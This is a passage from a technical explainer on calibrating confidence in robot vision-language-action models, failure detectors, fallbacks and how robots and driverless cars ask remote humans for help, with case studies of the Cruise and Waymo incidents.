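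Averaging over the seven dimensions hides differences between them. Their calibration errors differed by a factor of up to five, and no dimension was always the best or worst calibrated. For example, a gripper command appears in nearly every demonstration, while a large turn of the wrist may be rare. Zollo and Zemel therefore fitted a separate Platt scaling to each dimension before averaging. This consistently lowered the ECE compared with one scaling for all seven, in some cases by more than 20%.

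### How confidence changes during a run

Calibration improved sharply between the start of a run and its midpoint, then levelled off or worsened. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs also tended to be widest near the midpoint, when the camera has shown how the gripper and the object interact. A robot can't use this finding directly because the researchers measured progress as a share of each run's final length, which isn't known until the run ends.

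What a robot can do is start with movements that are safe whatever happens, such as approaching a bottle without touching it, and check its confidence before contact. Zollo and Zemel illustrate this with a rule that halts the arm only if two conditions hold:

- Confidence is in the lowest 10% for that point in the task.
- The gripper is within a few inches of an object or already touching one.

The rule was applied by hand to recordings of a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. In one run, confidence started low, rose, and then fell sharply before contact. The rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. Another run also started below the threshold, but away from any object, and the rule would have let it continue and succeed. In other examples, the rule would have interrupted a grasp that worked. These are only illustrations, and nobody has measured how often the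 rule is right.

### Learning confidence from how runs end

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues extend the Brier score to predictions made during a run. The sequential Brier score at time t is the average of (f − y)² over many runs, where f is the chance of success predicted at time t, and y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Suppose that, from the robot's present situation, a share p of runs succeeds. A prediction of f then has an average penalty of

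p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on f, so the best prediction is f = p. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which the robot picks its movements, and its value function gives the expected total reward from a given situation onwards. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, the expected reward is p. The policy's value function is therefore the best predictor under the sequential Brier score, and methods for learning value functions can also calibrate confidence.

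One such method is temporal-difference learning. The usual way to train a success predictor is to push every prediction in a run towards the run's final result. Temporal-difference learning pushes each prediction towards the next one, and only the last towards the result. Suppose the arm once took an unusual route to a familiar position, from which 90 of 100 runs succeed, and then failed. The usual training teaches the predictor that the unusual route leads to failure. Temporal-difference training gives the route a predicted chance of success near 0.9, because it led to a position from which most runs succeed.

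The researchers trained the same small network both ways on the internal features of four VLAs. The table gives the sequential Brier score on tasks not in the training data.

| VLA and setting | Usual training | Temporal-difference training |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 |
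| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 |

Half the Franka runs failed, so always predicting a 0.5 chance of failure would have scored 0.25, better than the usual training did. Ranking didn't always improve along with calibration. The AUROC, here the chance that a failed run is rated riskier than a successful one, rose from 0.65 to 0.83 for π0 but fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for OpenVLA in LIBERO.

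The method can also work without access to a model's internals. A network given only OpenVLA's action probabilities scored 0.197 in LIBERO, compared with 0.364 for the plain average of those probabilities. However, a predictor trained in LIBERO had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the WidowX arm, close to guessing, so a new robot or workplace needs its own labelled runs.

### Familiar situations and disagreeing copies

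Flow-matching VLAs have no action-token probabilities to read. *VLAConf* estimates how familiar the robot's situation is from the successful demonstrations in its training data:

1. The developer gives every moment in the demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s.
2. A small network learns to predict this list from the VLA's internal features and the time since the run began.
3. If n moments look alike, the network's best prediction is the average of n random lists. The positive and negative entries largely cancel, and the mean square of what is left is 1/n. A large output therefore signals an unfamiliar situation.
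4. The software takes the mean or the maximum of the outputs so far and converts it into a probability by Platt scaling, fitted to successful and failed runs.

The time matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift. On π0.5, a newer flow-matching VLA, *VLAConf* had an AUROC of 0.876 and a Brier score of 0.068. A baseline that always reported the average success rate had a better ECE (0.017 compared with 0.062) but a worse AUROC (0.5) and Brier score (0.094). *VLAConf*'s extra computation took about a millisecond.

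In a separate LIBERO test, an expert program took over briefly when confidence was low. When it helped in 10% of 300 runs, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Helping in about as many randomly chosen runs raised success only to 89.7%. But the researchers chose which runs to help after looking at confidence over each complete recording, which a robot can't do during a run. When confidence-based help was given in 30% of runs, success was 92.0%, lower than with help in 10%. Calling the expert at a fixed time reached 94.0% with help in 27% of runs.

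The results on a real arm are weaker. The Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's success rate would have given better scores of 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. The 151 real runs therefore don't show that the confidence value can be used to identify failures within a task.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two copies of a VLA, fine-tuned on the same data in different orders. Flow matching turns random noise into a movement in small steps, ten in the paper's tests. At each step, the network outputs a velocity that sets the next change. The method follows one copy's path and adds up the squared differences between the two copies' velocities, with more weight on later steps. If the data contain two good ways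 to grasp a cup, both copies learn both ways and their velocities still agree. The velocities tend to differ where the data were too sparse to teach the copies what to do.

This method had an average balanced accuracy of 72% across a simple simulation, a perturbed version of LIBERO and a real arm, compared with 64% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the mean of two rates: the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. On the real arm, the second copy gave a balanced accuracy of 73% and added 89 milliseconds to each decision. Four copies gave 78% but added 251 milliseconds. Adding noise to one copy's weights, which avoids training another, gave 68% and added 29 milliseconds. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a signal that needs no second copy or extra training, the acceleration along the path from noise to movement.

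### What failure detectors monitor

A failure detector needs a score that rises when a run is going wrong and a limit at which to raise the alarm, but the score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. The main designs differ in what they monitor and in whether they need examples of failure. *SAFE* (2025) learns from both successful and failed runs. FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), and FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), need only successful runs. *INSIGHT* (2025) is a method for deciding when a VLA should request help.

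| Detector | What it monitors | What triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | The VLA's internal features | A learned failure score above a limit that changes over the run |
| FAIL-Detect | How unusual the robot's observations are, among other scores | One score above a limit that changes over the run |
| FIPER | How unusual the observations are, and how scattered the planned movements are | Both scores above their limits over a short time window |
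| INSIGHT | The sequence of uncertainties in the VLA's action tokens | A classifier's judgement that the robot needs help |

SAFE relies on the finding that a VLA's internal features look similar in failing runs, even across different tasks. In one run, the features moved into this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot. A network with one or two layers learns to recognise the zone from runs that people have labelled only as successes or failures. On new tasks in simulation, SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC of the score that did best in FAIL-Detect's own tests fell from 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. A VLA can often handle a new task, so a detector that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure raises too many false alarms.

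FIPER raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unusual and its planned movements are scattered at the same time. To measure how unusual an observation is, FIPER trains a network on successful runs to copy the output of a second, fixed random network. The trained network copies well on familiar observations and poorly on new ones. To measure how scattered the movements are, the software samples a batch of planned movements and computes their entropy. The entropy stays low if the movements fall into a few tight groups, such as grasping from the left or from the right. Their variance would be high in that case, even though the plans are clear.

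*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one fires. Suppose each detector catches 80% of failures, wrongly stops 10% of good runs, and errs independently of the other. Stopping the robot when either one fires would catch 96% of failures and wrongly stop 19% of good runs. Requiring both to fire would lower those figures to 64% and 1%.

INSIGHT found that labels marking when help was needed made the triggers more reliable, while coarser labels were noisier but still useful. It also found that a classifier that used changes in uncertainty over time predicted the need for help far better than a single overall score per sequence did.

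### Early warnings and false alarms

SAFE, FIPER and several later detectors set the limit with a version of conformal prediction for whole curves. The developer records the failure score over time in successful runs and computes its average at each moment. The limit is this average plus a margin, chosen so that a new successful run stays below the limit throughout with a probability of, say, 95%. Because the limit changes over time, a score that is normal during a difficult grasp can raise an alarm while the arm is travelling.

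This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never fires would satisfy it. SAFE sets its thresholds on familiar tasks, so the false-alarm rate is not guaranteed on new ones, where the detector is most needed. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues used only 10 successful runs per task on the real arm, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

A wider margin reduces false alarms but delays true ones. If a failing run's score starts at an average of 0.2 and rises by 0.1 per second, it crosses a limit of 0.35 after 1.5 seconds and a limit of 0.5 after 3 seconds, when the robot may already have dropped the bolt. *FailureSpot* plots accuracy against detection time for a range of margins. To make this plot, a developer needs some failed runs for testing, even if the detector was trained without any.

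How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how often the robot fails. The method with two copies raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that check only for unusual observations. If that figure and the balanced accuracy of 72% describe the same runs, the method detected about 63% of failures. In 1,000 runs of a robot that fails 5% of the time, it would then raise about 32 true alarms and 180 false ones. If every alarm stopped the line and called the operator, more than five in six of those calls would be unnecessary.

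### Responses milder than a stop

An alarm that is usually false should trigger a response that takes little time or computation. In *Look Where It Matters* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a robot checks whether it is unsure of its next movement by sampling several options. If they disagree, it enlarges the relevant part of the camera image and plans again. It took this second look in about 30% of planning steps. Average success in LIBERO rose from 94.2% to 98.4%, but about 3 points of that gain came from a separate change to the image encoder.

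*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) pauses the robot only when the VLA's internal state is far from those in successful runs. Otherwise, the robot samples several movements and carries out the one that a learned model predicts is closest to what an expert would do. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026), when the robot is less certain, it carries out less of a planned movement before planning again.

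### Acting, asking or requesting a correction

None of these responses helps if the robot doesn't know what the person wants, or can't do it. Yuan and colleagues use the conformal set described earlier to tell these two cases apart. Their example is a robot that puts a block into a hole. The table uses an illustrative cut-off of 0.3.

| Instruction | Back left hole | Back right hole | None of the above | Response |
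|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the block in the hole in the back left corner" | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Carries out the movement |
| "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Asks, "Left or right?" |
| "Put the block in the front left hole" | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Asks a person to correct the movement |

An uncalibrated model often misses the second and third cases. If all the sampled movements lead to the right-hand hole, it tends to approve them without considering that the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and judge the movements against each one.

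They tested the method on a real arm with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions per task. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | Cup: clear, ambiguous | Block: clear, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Movement network alone | 35%, 35% | 30%, 30% |
| Uncalibrated model picks a movement | 80%, 50% | 65%, 40% |
| Calibrated model, with questions | 85%, 65% | 70%, 55% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90%, 80% | 75%, 70% |

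Most of the gain on clear instructions came from choosing among several movements, while questions and corrections helped mainly with ambiguous instructions. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a rise from 50% to 65% is only three more successes. The method's reported intervention rates are low, but each question counts as a single time step, however long the person takes to answer. The robot runs the check only two or three times per task, before phases such as grasping and placing, so it would need a separate failure detector to notice a bolt slipping between checks.

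### Two thresholds and a minimum pause

When a gate runs many times a second, the robot stops and starts repeatedly if its confidence hovers around the threshold. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a lower threshold for stopping and a higher one for starting again. A refractory time, a minimum pause after each stop, also helps.

The table follows an arm for 0.8 seconds under three rules. All three stop it when confidence falls below 0.80.

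| Time (s) | Confidence | Restart above 0.80 | Restart above 0.80, after at least 0.3 s | Restart above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.86 | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | Restarts | Waits | Waits |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | Stops | Waits | Waits |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | Restarts | Restarts | Waits |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | Stops | Stops | Waits |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | Restarts | Waits | Waits |
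| 0.7 | 0.88 | Moves | Waits | Waits |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | Moves | Restarts | Restarts |

With a single threshold, the arm stops three times in half a second. Each stop jerks the load, and people nearby can't tell what the arm will do next. The minimum pause reduces the number of stops to two, and the higher restart threshold reduces it to one. The two work well together because confidence sometimes jumps past both thresholds within a few readings.

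The developer should keep the stopping threshold at the value based on the costs or the promised error rate, and add the gap above it. Lowering the stopping threshold to 0.70 would also prevent the stuttering, but the arm would keep moving at confidence values that the site had judged too low. For the same reason, the minimum pause must delay only restarts, never stops.

Averaging recent values smooths the signal too, but it delays the response. If confidence drops suddenly from 0.90 to 0.50, the average of the last five values is 0.82 after one reading and 0.74 after two, so the arm stops one reading late.

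A pause also needs a time limit. Confidence can recover while the arm stands still if a person walks out of view, but not if the doubt comes from a bad grip. After a few seconds without recovery, the robot should move on to another response, such as asking the operator. Some failure scores can't show recovery. One version of SAFE, for example, adds up its outputs over the run, so its score can only rise. A developer can use such a score to end a run, but needs another signal to decide when a paused run may continue.

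### Choosing a safe fallback

The right fallback depends on what the robot is doing when the gate blocks an action, because stopping is not always safest. An arm that freezes while a heavy part is slipping from its gripper may drop the part, and an arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against the table keeps pressing.

| Fallback | When it suits | What to check before using it |
|---|---|---|
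| Hold still | The load is secure and the arm is in nobody's way | The arm isn't pressing on anyone |
| Put the part down | The grip is weak or the pause may be long | The surface below is free |
| Retreat | The arm blocks a person's way or a machine's path | The way back is clear, and nothing is caught on the arm |
| Open the gripper | The gripper has trapped a hand or clothing | The falling part can't hurt anyone |

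The check should rely as little as possible on the model whose low confidence triggered the fallback. If the VLA has misinterpreted the scene, its prediction that the way back is clear may also be wrong. A force sensor or a light curtain provides independent evidence.

Decision time also limits what the gate can do. On π0.5, a decision with a *VLAConf* confidence value took about 165 milliseconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 8 centimetres in that time, before it begins to brake. Lyu and colleagues describe their monitor as a complement to the low-level safety controllers that work closer to the motors. The bolt cell's speed limit near people belongs in such a controller.

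A developer can test a fallback by triggering it on purpose at many points in ordinary runs, including the worst moments, such as halfway through an insertion. Whatever goes wrong in these tests can also go wrong after a false alarm. If the arm drops one part in 50 when it stops suddenly, a confidence threshold that stops it too often will lead to broken parts that the robot would otherwise have delivered.

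### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to the report, the Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

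The car's fallback was to pull over, which is often sensible because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was under the car. Exponent found that her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

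In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. It reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the collision-detection system could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was.

The decision to pull over depended on a classification that could be wrong, so it needed its own confidence threshold, which can be set from the loss matrix. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only if its confidence that nobody is underneath or in front of it is above 99.99%. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of them can't be that confident, so it should stay still, switch on its hazard lights and call a person who can look.

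## Asking a person for help

When a gate sends a case to a person, that person may be busy with another robot, see only a blurred picture or give the wrong answer. The developer therefore has to decide what the robot asks, whom it asks, what evidence it shows, how long it waits and what it does if nobody replies. The table compares two requests in the bolt cell.

| | Careless request | Better request |
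|---|---|---|
| Question | "OK to continue?" | "Which bolt goes in tray 1: M5, M6, M8, another part, or can't tell?" |
| Person | Whoever is nearest | The shift leader, who has the job sheet |
| Evidence | None | The original instruction and a current picture of the tray |
| Time limit | None | One minute |
| If nobody answers | The arm uses its best guess | The arm leaves tray 1 empty and starts the next job |

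### Open questions, multiple choice and yes or no

An open question such as "What should I put in tray 1?" works even if the robot can't list possible answers. But the person has to work out the problem, and the software has to interpret the reply. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) favours offering the most likely options, as KnowNo does, over asking a yes-or-no question, because a "no" may only lead to more questions.

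Suppose the robot gives M6 a probability of 0.5, M5 0.3 and M8 0.2. If it asks a yes-or-no question, "M6?", it has to follow up with "M5?" half the time, so it asks 1.5 questions on average. With a multiple-choice question, it would need to ask only one. If M6 has a probability of 0.95, the yes-or-no approach averages only 1.05 questions, and each is quicker to read. However, a hurried person can say yes without looking.

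A list of answers needs "none of these" and "can't tell" as options, or a person who can't see the right answer will pick the closest one. The survey also recommends mentioning what the robot has found, as in "I cannot find X, but I can see Y", which gives the person more information to help with.

Language models don't reliably choose a good form of question on their own. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) examined the questions that models wrote after a robot had failed to grasp or detect an object. Neither of the two main models, Qwen and Cosmos, ever asked what went wrong, even when it had just declined to name a cause. Cosmos always asked for confirmation of a cause it already suspected, and Qwen did so in 97% of its questions about detection failures. At most 14% of the questions were about the cause the model was least sure of.

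A robot's question can mislead the person who answers it. If the robot asks "Did the bolt slip?" when its camera had located the bolt incorrectly, someone who wasn't watching closely may say yes, and a technician will repair a working gripper. A developer can reduce this risk by having the software choose the question from the stored probabilities and using the language model only to word it.

### Wording and the listener

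*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes a method by Tellex and colleagues called inverse semantics. The robot estimates how a listener would respond to each possible request and picks the wording most likely to lead to the right action. With three bolts on the bench, "Hand me the bolt" gives a one-in-three chance of getting the right one, so the robot would use the longer "Hand me the M6 bolt from the left bin".

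The longer wording may still fail with a remote operator who sees only the gripper's camera and doesn't know which bin is on the left. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* points out that earlier work had not tested how people with different knowledge of the scene respond to the same request. A developer should test each request with the people who will answer it, on the screen they will use.

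Asking strangers on the street for help is harder. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), 21 participants found spoken requests clear, but 16 commented on their rudeness, and one worried that the robot might hurt people who ignored it. More playful or emotional ways of seeking help seemed less demanding but were harder to understand. People may also become less willing to help if a robot keeps asking. *Help, Anyone?* (2016) notes that most earlier studies assumed a robot would need help only once.

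### What the robot does while it waits

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles how their remote staff help the vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional said that its cars stop and send a remote agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. May Mobility said that its system blocks expired commands. A robot needs to check for these because an approval may arrive after a cyclist has moved into the path.

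The companies' average one-way transmission delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The worst reported delay was 500 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

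When a robot asks a person for advice, the time the person takes to answer usually matters more than the network delay. A car at 35 miles per hour travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds and 78 metres in 5 seconds. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars receive an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, keep control while they wait, and resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

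All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company has enough staff for a day with unusually many requests for help.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator this account of the day:

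- **12 PM:** The cars began to detect dark signals and had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- **About 3 PM:** Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 PM:** Confirmation requests rose far above their usual number, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited.
- **About 5:55 PM:** Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up the work of parking or recalling cars.

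Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some had other causes, such as congestion.

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's filing shows that this is the number of stops, about two per car.

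The cars could handle most dark traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day and attributes the delays to a spike in requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

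That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the software decides when to ask for help and what to do while it waits. A car can wait safely in a traffic lane for a few seconds, but waiting there becomes dangerous after several minutes.

### Requests with a shared cause

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. Waymo does not publish the request rate or the average handling time, so the rates below are assumptions.

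If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars sends a request every 40 minutes, the agents receive 75 a minute and are busy about half the time. If each car sends one every 20 minutes, the agents receive 150 a minute, and a queue forms.

The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. The agents can answer 140 requests a minute, and each moving car sends one every 20 minutes on average, so the agents can keep 140 × 20 = 2,800 cars moving. The other 200 are waiting or getting help, and each gets an answer about 200/140 = 1.4 minutes after asking. The table applies the same calculation to other rates.

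| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute at first | Cars held up once the queue settles | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 75 | 37 | 0.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 150 | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 1,600 | 11 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 2,300 | 16 minutes |

Halving the driving time from 40 to 20 minutes adds less than a minute to the wait, but halving it again to 10 adds about ten minutes. Managers who look only at the usual waiting time will get little warning of this larger increase.

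On an ordinary day, the cars request help for unrelated reasons, so the total stays fairly steady. With an average of 75 requests a minute, the count typically varies by about 9, and chance alone would almost never push it to 140. In a blackout, every car in the area faces the same uncertainty within a few minutes, so their requests rise together.

A confidence threshold tuned on one robot can't account for the delays that arise when many robots ask for help. In a test with a single car at an unlit traffic light, a human agent answers within seconds, so asking seems to cause little delay. When hundreds of cars use the same threshold, each question also delays the others, and a stopped car may block a car that already has its answer.

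The share of requests that cars resolve by themselves can change too. Suppose cars normally resolve 90% of requests and agents answer the other 10%. If the cars can resolve only half during a blackout, the agents' work grows fivefold even if the number of requests stays the same.

The total number of dark-signal crossings doesn't explain Waymo's backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had prompted requests, the average between noon and 11 PM would have been about 11 a minute, far below the assumed capacity of 140 a minute. Requests arriving in bunches, longer handling times or a shortage of qualified agents could explain the backlog. Waymo matches each request only with an agent certified for that type, and its agents also serve other cities.

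In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that another factor may be poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He says these can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. He also notes that clearing a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and can offer fewer robotaxis or bring in more staff. An operator could let one answer serve several robots, for instance by confirming once that the lights at an intersection are dark. A mistake would then affect every robot that uses the answer. The answer should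 therefore cover only the shared fact, and each car should still check for traffic itself.

A fix for one problem that makes many robots ask for help at once may not help with the next. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after cars got stuck on flooded streets, but it doesn't mention whether help requests piled up. Before deployment, a developer can simulate the whole fleet facing the same problem at once, such as a power cut, a flood or a new label on every bolt bin, and measure how long the last robot waits for help.

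### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 AM on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus, and the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt, but Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped in this situation.

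The NTSB's account doesn't state what the agent saw or whether the wording contributed to the error. The question does have two weaknesses. It combines two facts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. It also doesn't mention that the car will drive on after a "No". A safer request would show a few seconds of video, because a single frame can catch a flashing light while it is dark, and offer these answers:

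- Stop arm out or red lights flashing
- Stop arm in and lights off
- Can't tell

Only the second answer should allow the car to move, and only if its own sensors agree.

Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office wrote in its report that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The companies' examples mostly concern suggested paths, which a car can check against its sensor data. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the car can reject it. A wrong answer is much harder to reject when the car sent the question because its confidence was low.

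Waymo's cars had also passed school buses for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that made a car conclude it was in the way of the bus and should move on. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, before the January case.

Talk1370 reports that the NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March 2026 to its investigation. When the investigation opened in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months.

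On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If agents' answers contributed to other cases, changing the car's own reasoning would not be enough to prevent them.

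### When the person gives the wrong answer

A loss matrix can show how human error changes the best response. Suppose the loss is 20 for carrying out an unsafe action, 4 for refusing a safe one and 1 for asking a question. Let p be the probability that the action is unsafe. The expected loss is then 20p for acting and 4(1 − p) for refusing. If the person always answers correctly, the loss for asking is 1, so asking is better than acting when p is above 0.05 and better than refusing when p is below 0.75.

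Now suppose that the person wrongly approves 20% of unsafe actions, and the robot does as it is told. Asking then costs

1 + 0.20 × 20p = 1 + 4p.

This is less than 20p when p is above 0.0625 and less than 4(1 − p) when p is below 0.375. More generally, if the person wrongly approves a share e of unsafe actions, asking is best when p is between 1/(20(1 − e)) and 3/(4 + 20e).

| Unsafe actions wrongly approved | Asking is best when the chance of danger is |
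|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 to 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.053 to 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.0625 to 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.10 to 0.21 |

The upper limit moves much more than the lower one. When answers are unreliable, the robot should therefore refuse more of the probably dangerous actions without asking, but act alone only slightly more often. At p = 0.5, a robot that assumes perfect answers will ask, even though with 20% wrong approvals the expected loss is 3 for asking and 2 for refusing.

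Long queues also narrow the range in which asking is best. If waiting raises the penalty for asking from 1 to 3, that range covers only danger levels between 0.15 and 0.25, even with perfect answers. A gate that receives the current waiting time can adjust for this, but the robot would then act without asking at danger levels of up to 0.15, perhaps during an emergency. The site may prefer to keep the limit for acting fixed, so that long queues lead only to more refusals.

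A second person can check the approvals. Suppose both people wrongly approve 20% of unsafe actions and err independently, and the robot acts only if both approve. It asks the second person only if the first approves, which happens in a fraction 1 − 0.8p of cases. The expected loss from wrong approvals falls to 0.04 × 20p = 0.8p. With each question counted as a loss of 1, the total is 1 + (1 − 0.8p) + 0.8p = 2. Two answers are better than one when p is above 0.25, and better than refusing when p is below 0.5. If both people look at the same blurred picture, their errors won't be independent, and the second answer will add little.

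The robot should also weigh an answer against its own evidence. If a car's confidence is calibrated and it is 90% sure that a school bus has its signals on, the signals will be on in about 900 of 1,000 such cases. Agents wrongly say "No" for 20% of the 900 active buses, or 180, and correctly say "No" for all 100 inactive ones. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still 180/280, or 64%. With the costs above, driving on would be better than staying only if that chance were below about 17%. Staying also causes a shorter delay here than in most cases, because the bus will soon pull in its stop arms.

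A company can estimate its agents' error rate by mixing recorded cases with known answers into their work. These need to include many unsafe cases, because an agent who approves everything would score well if nearly every request were safe. Waymo told Markey that it measures correctness and handling time. A company that rewards speed more than accuracy may shorten the queue but get more wrong approvals.

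### Limits on requests and learning from the answers

An operator's time limits how often robots can ask for help. Suppose one operator supervises 12 arms, each making 60 decisions an hour, and each answer takes a minute. If the arms ask for help with 5% of their decisions, they send 36 requests an hour and take up 60% of the operator's time. At 10%, they send 72, which is more than the 60 the operator could answer without a break.

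When the robots reach the limit, any robot that needs more help should use a safe fallback and never act on a best guess. The system should also stop handling requests in order of arrival. A car that is blocking an ambulance should get help before one that is parked, and a quick question may deserve to go before a slow one if waiting is equally harmful for both robots. Waymo told San Francisco officials that it had introduced a form of triage after the blackout.

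The better remedy is for the robot to need less help. If the shift leader answers "M6" for tray 1, the arm can store that answer and avoid asking again. The stored answer needs to expire, for example at the end of the job, or the arm could use the wrong bolt in a later product.

Answers can also become training data. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. It credits the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. These figures are shares of all interactions, not rates per mile, so they don't show by themselves that the cars ask for help less often. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially but gives no numbers.

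Wrong answers can enter the training data in the same way. If a developer had used the "No" from Austin as a label, the car would have learned that a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms is inactive. Before training on answers, the developer should compare them with what happened next and have a second person review any that allowed a risky action.

### Home robots and remote staff

A home robot may need a person to guide its movements because an answer on a screen isn't enough. 1X Technologies offered its humanoid robot NEO for pre-order at $20,000, or $499 a month, with remote control by staff as part of the service. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO could do only very basic tasks alone, such as opening a door. For longer chores, the owner would schedule a session in which a 1X employee in California operated the robot, using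 its cameras and microphones to see and hear.

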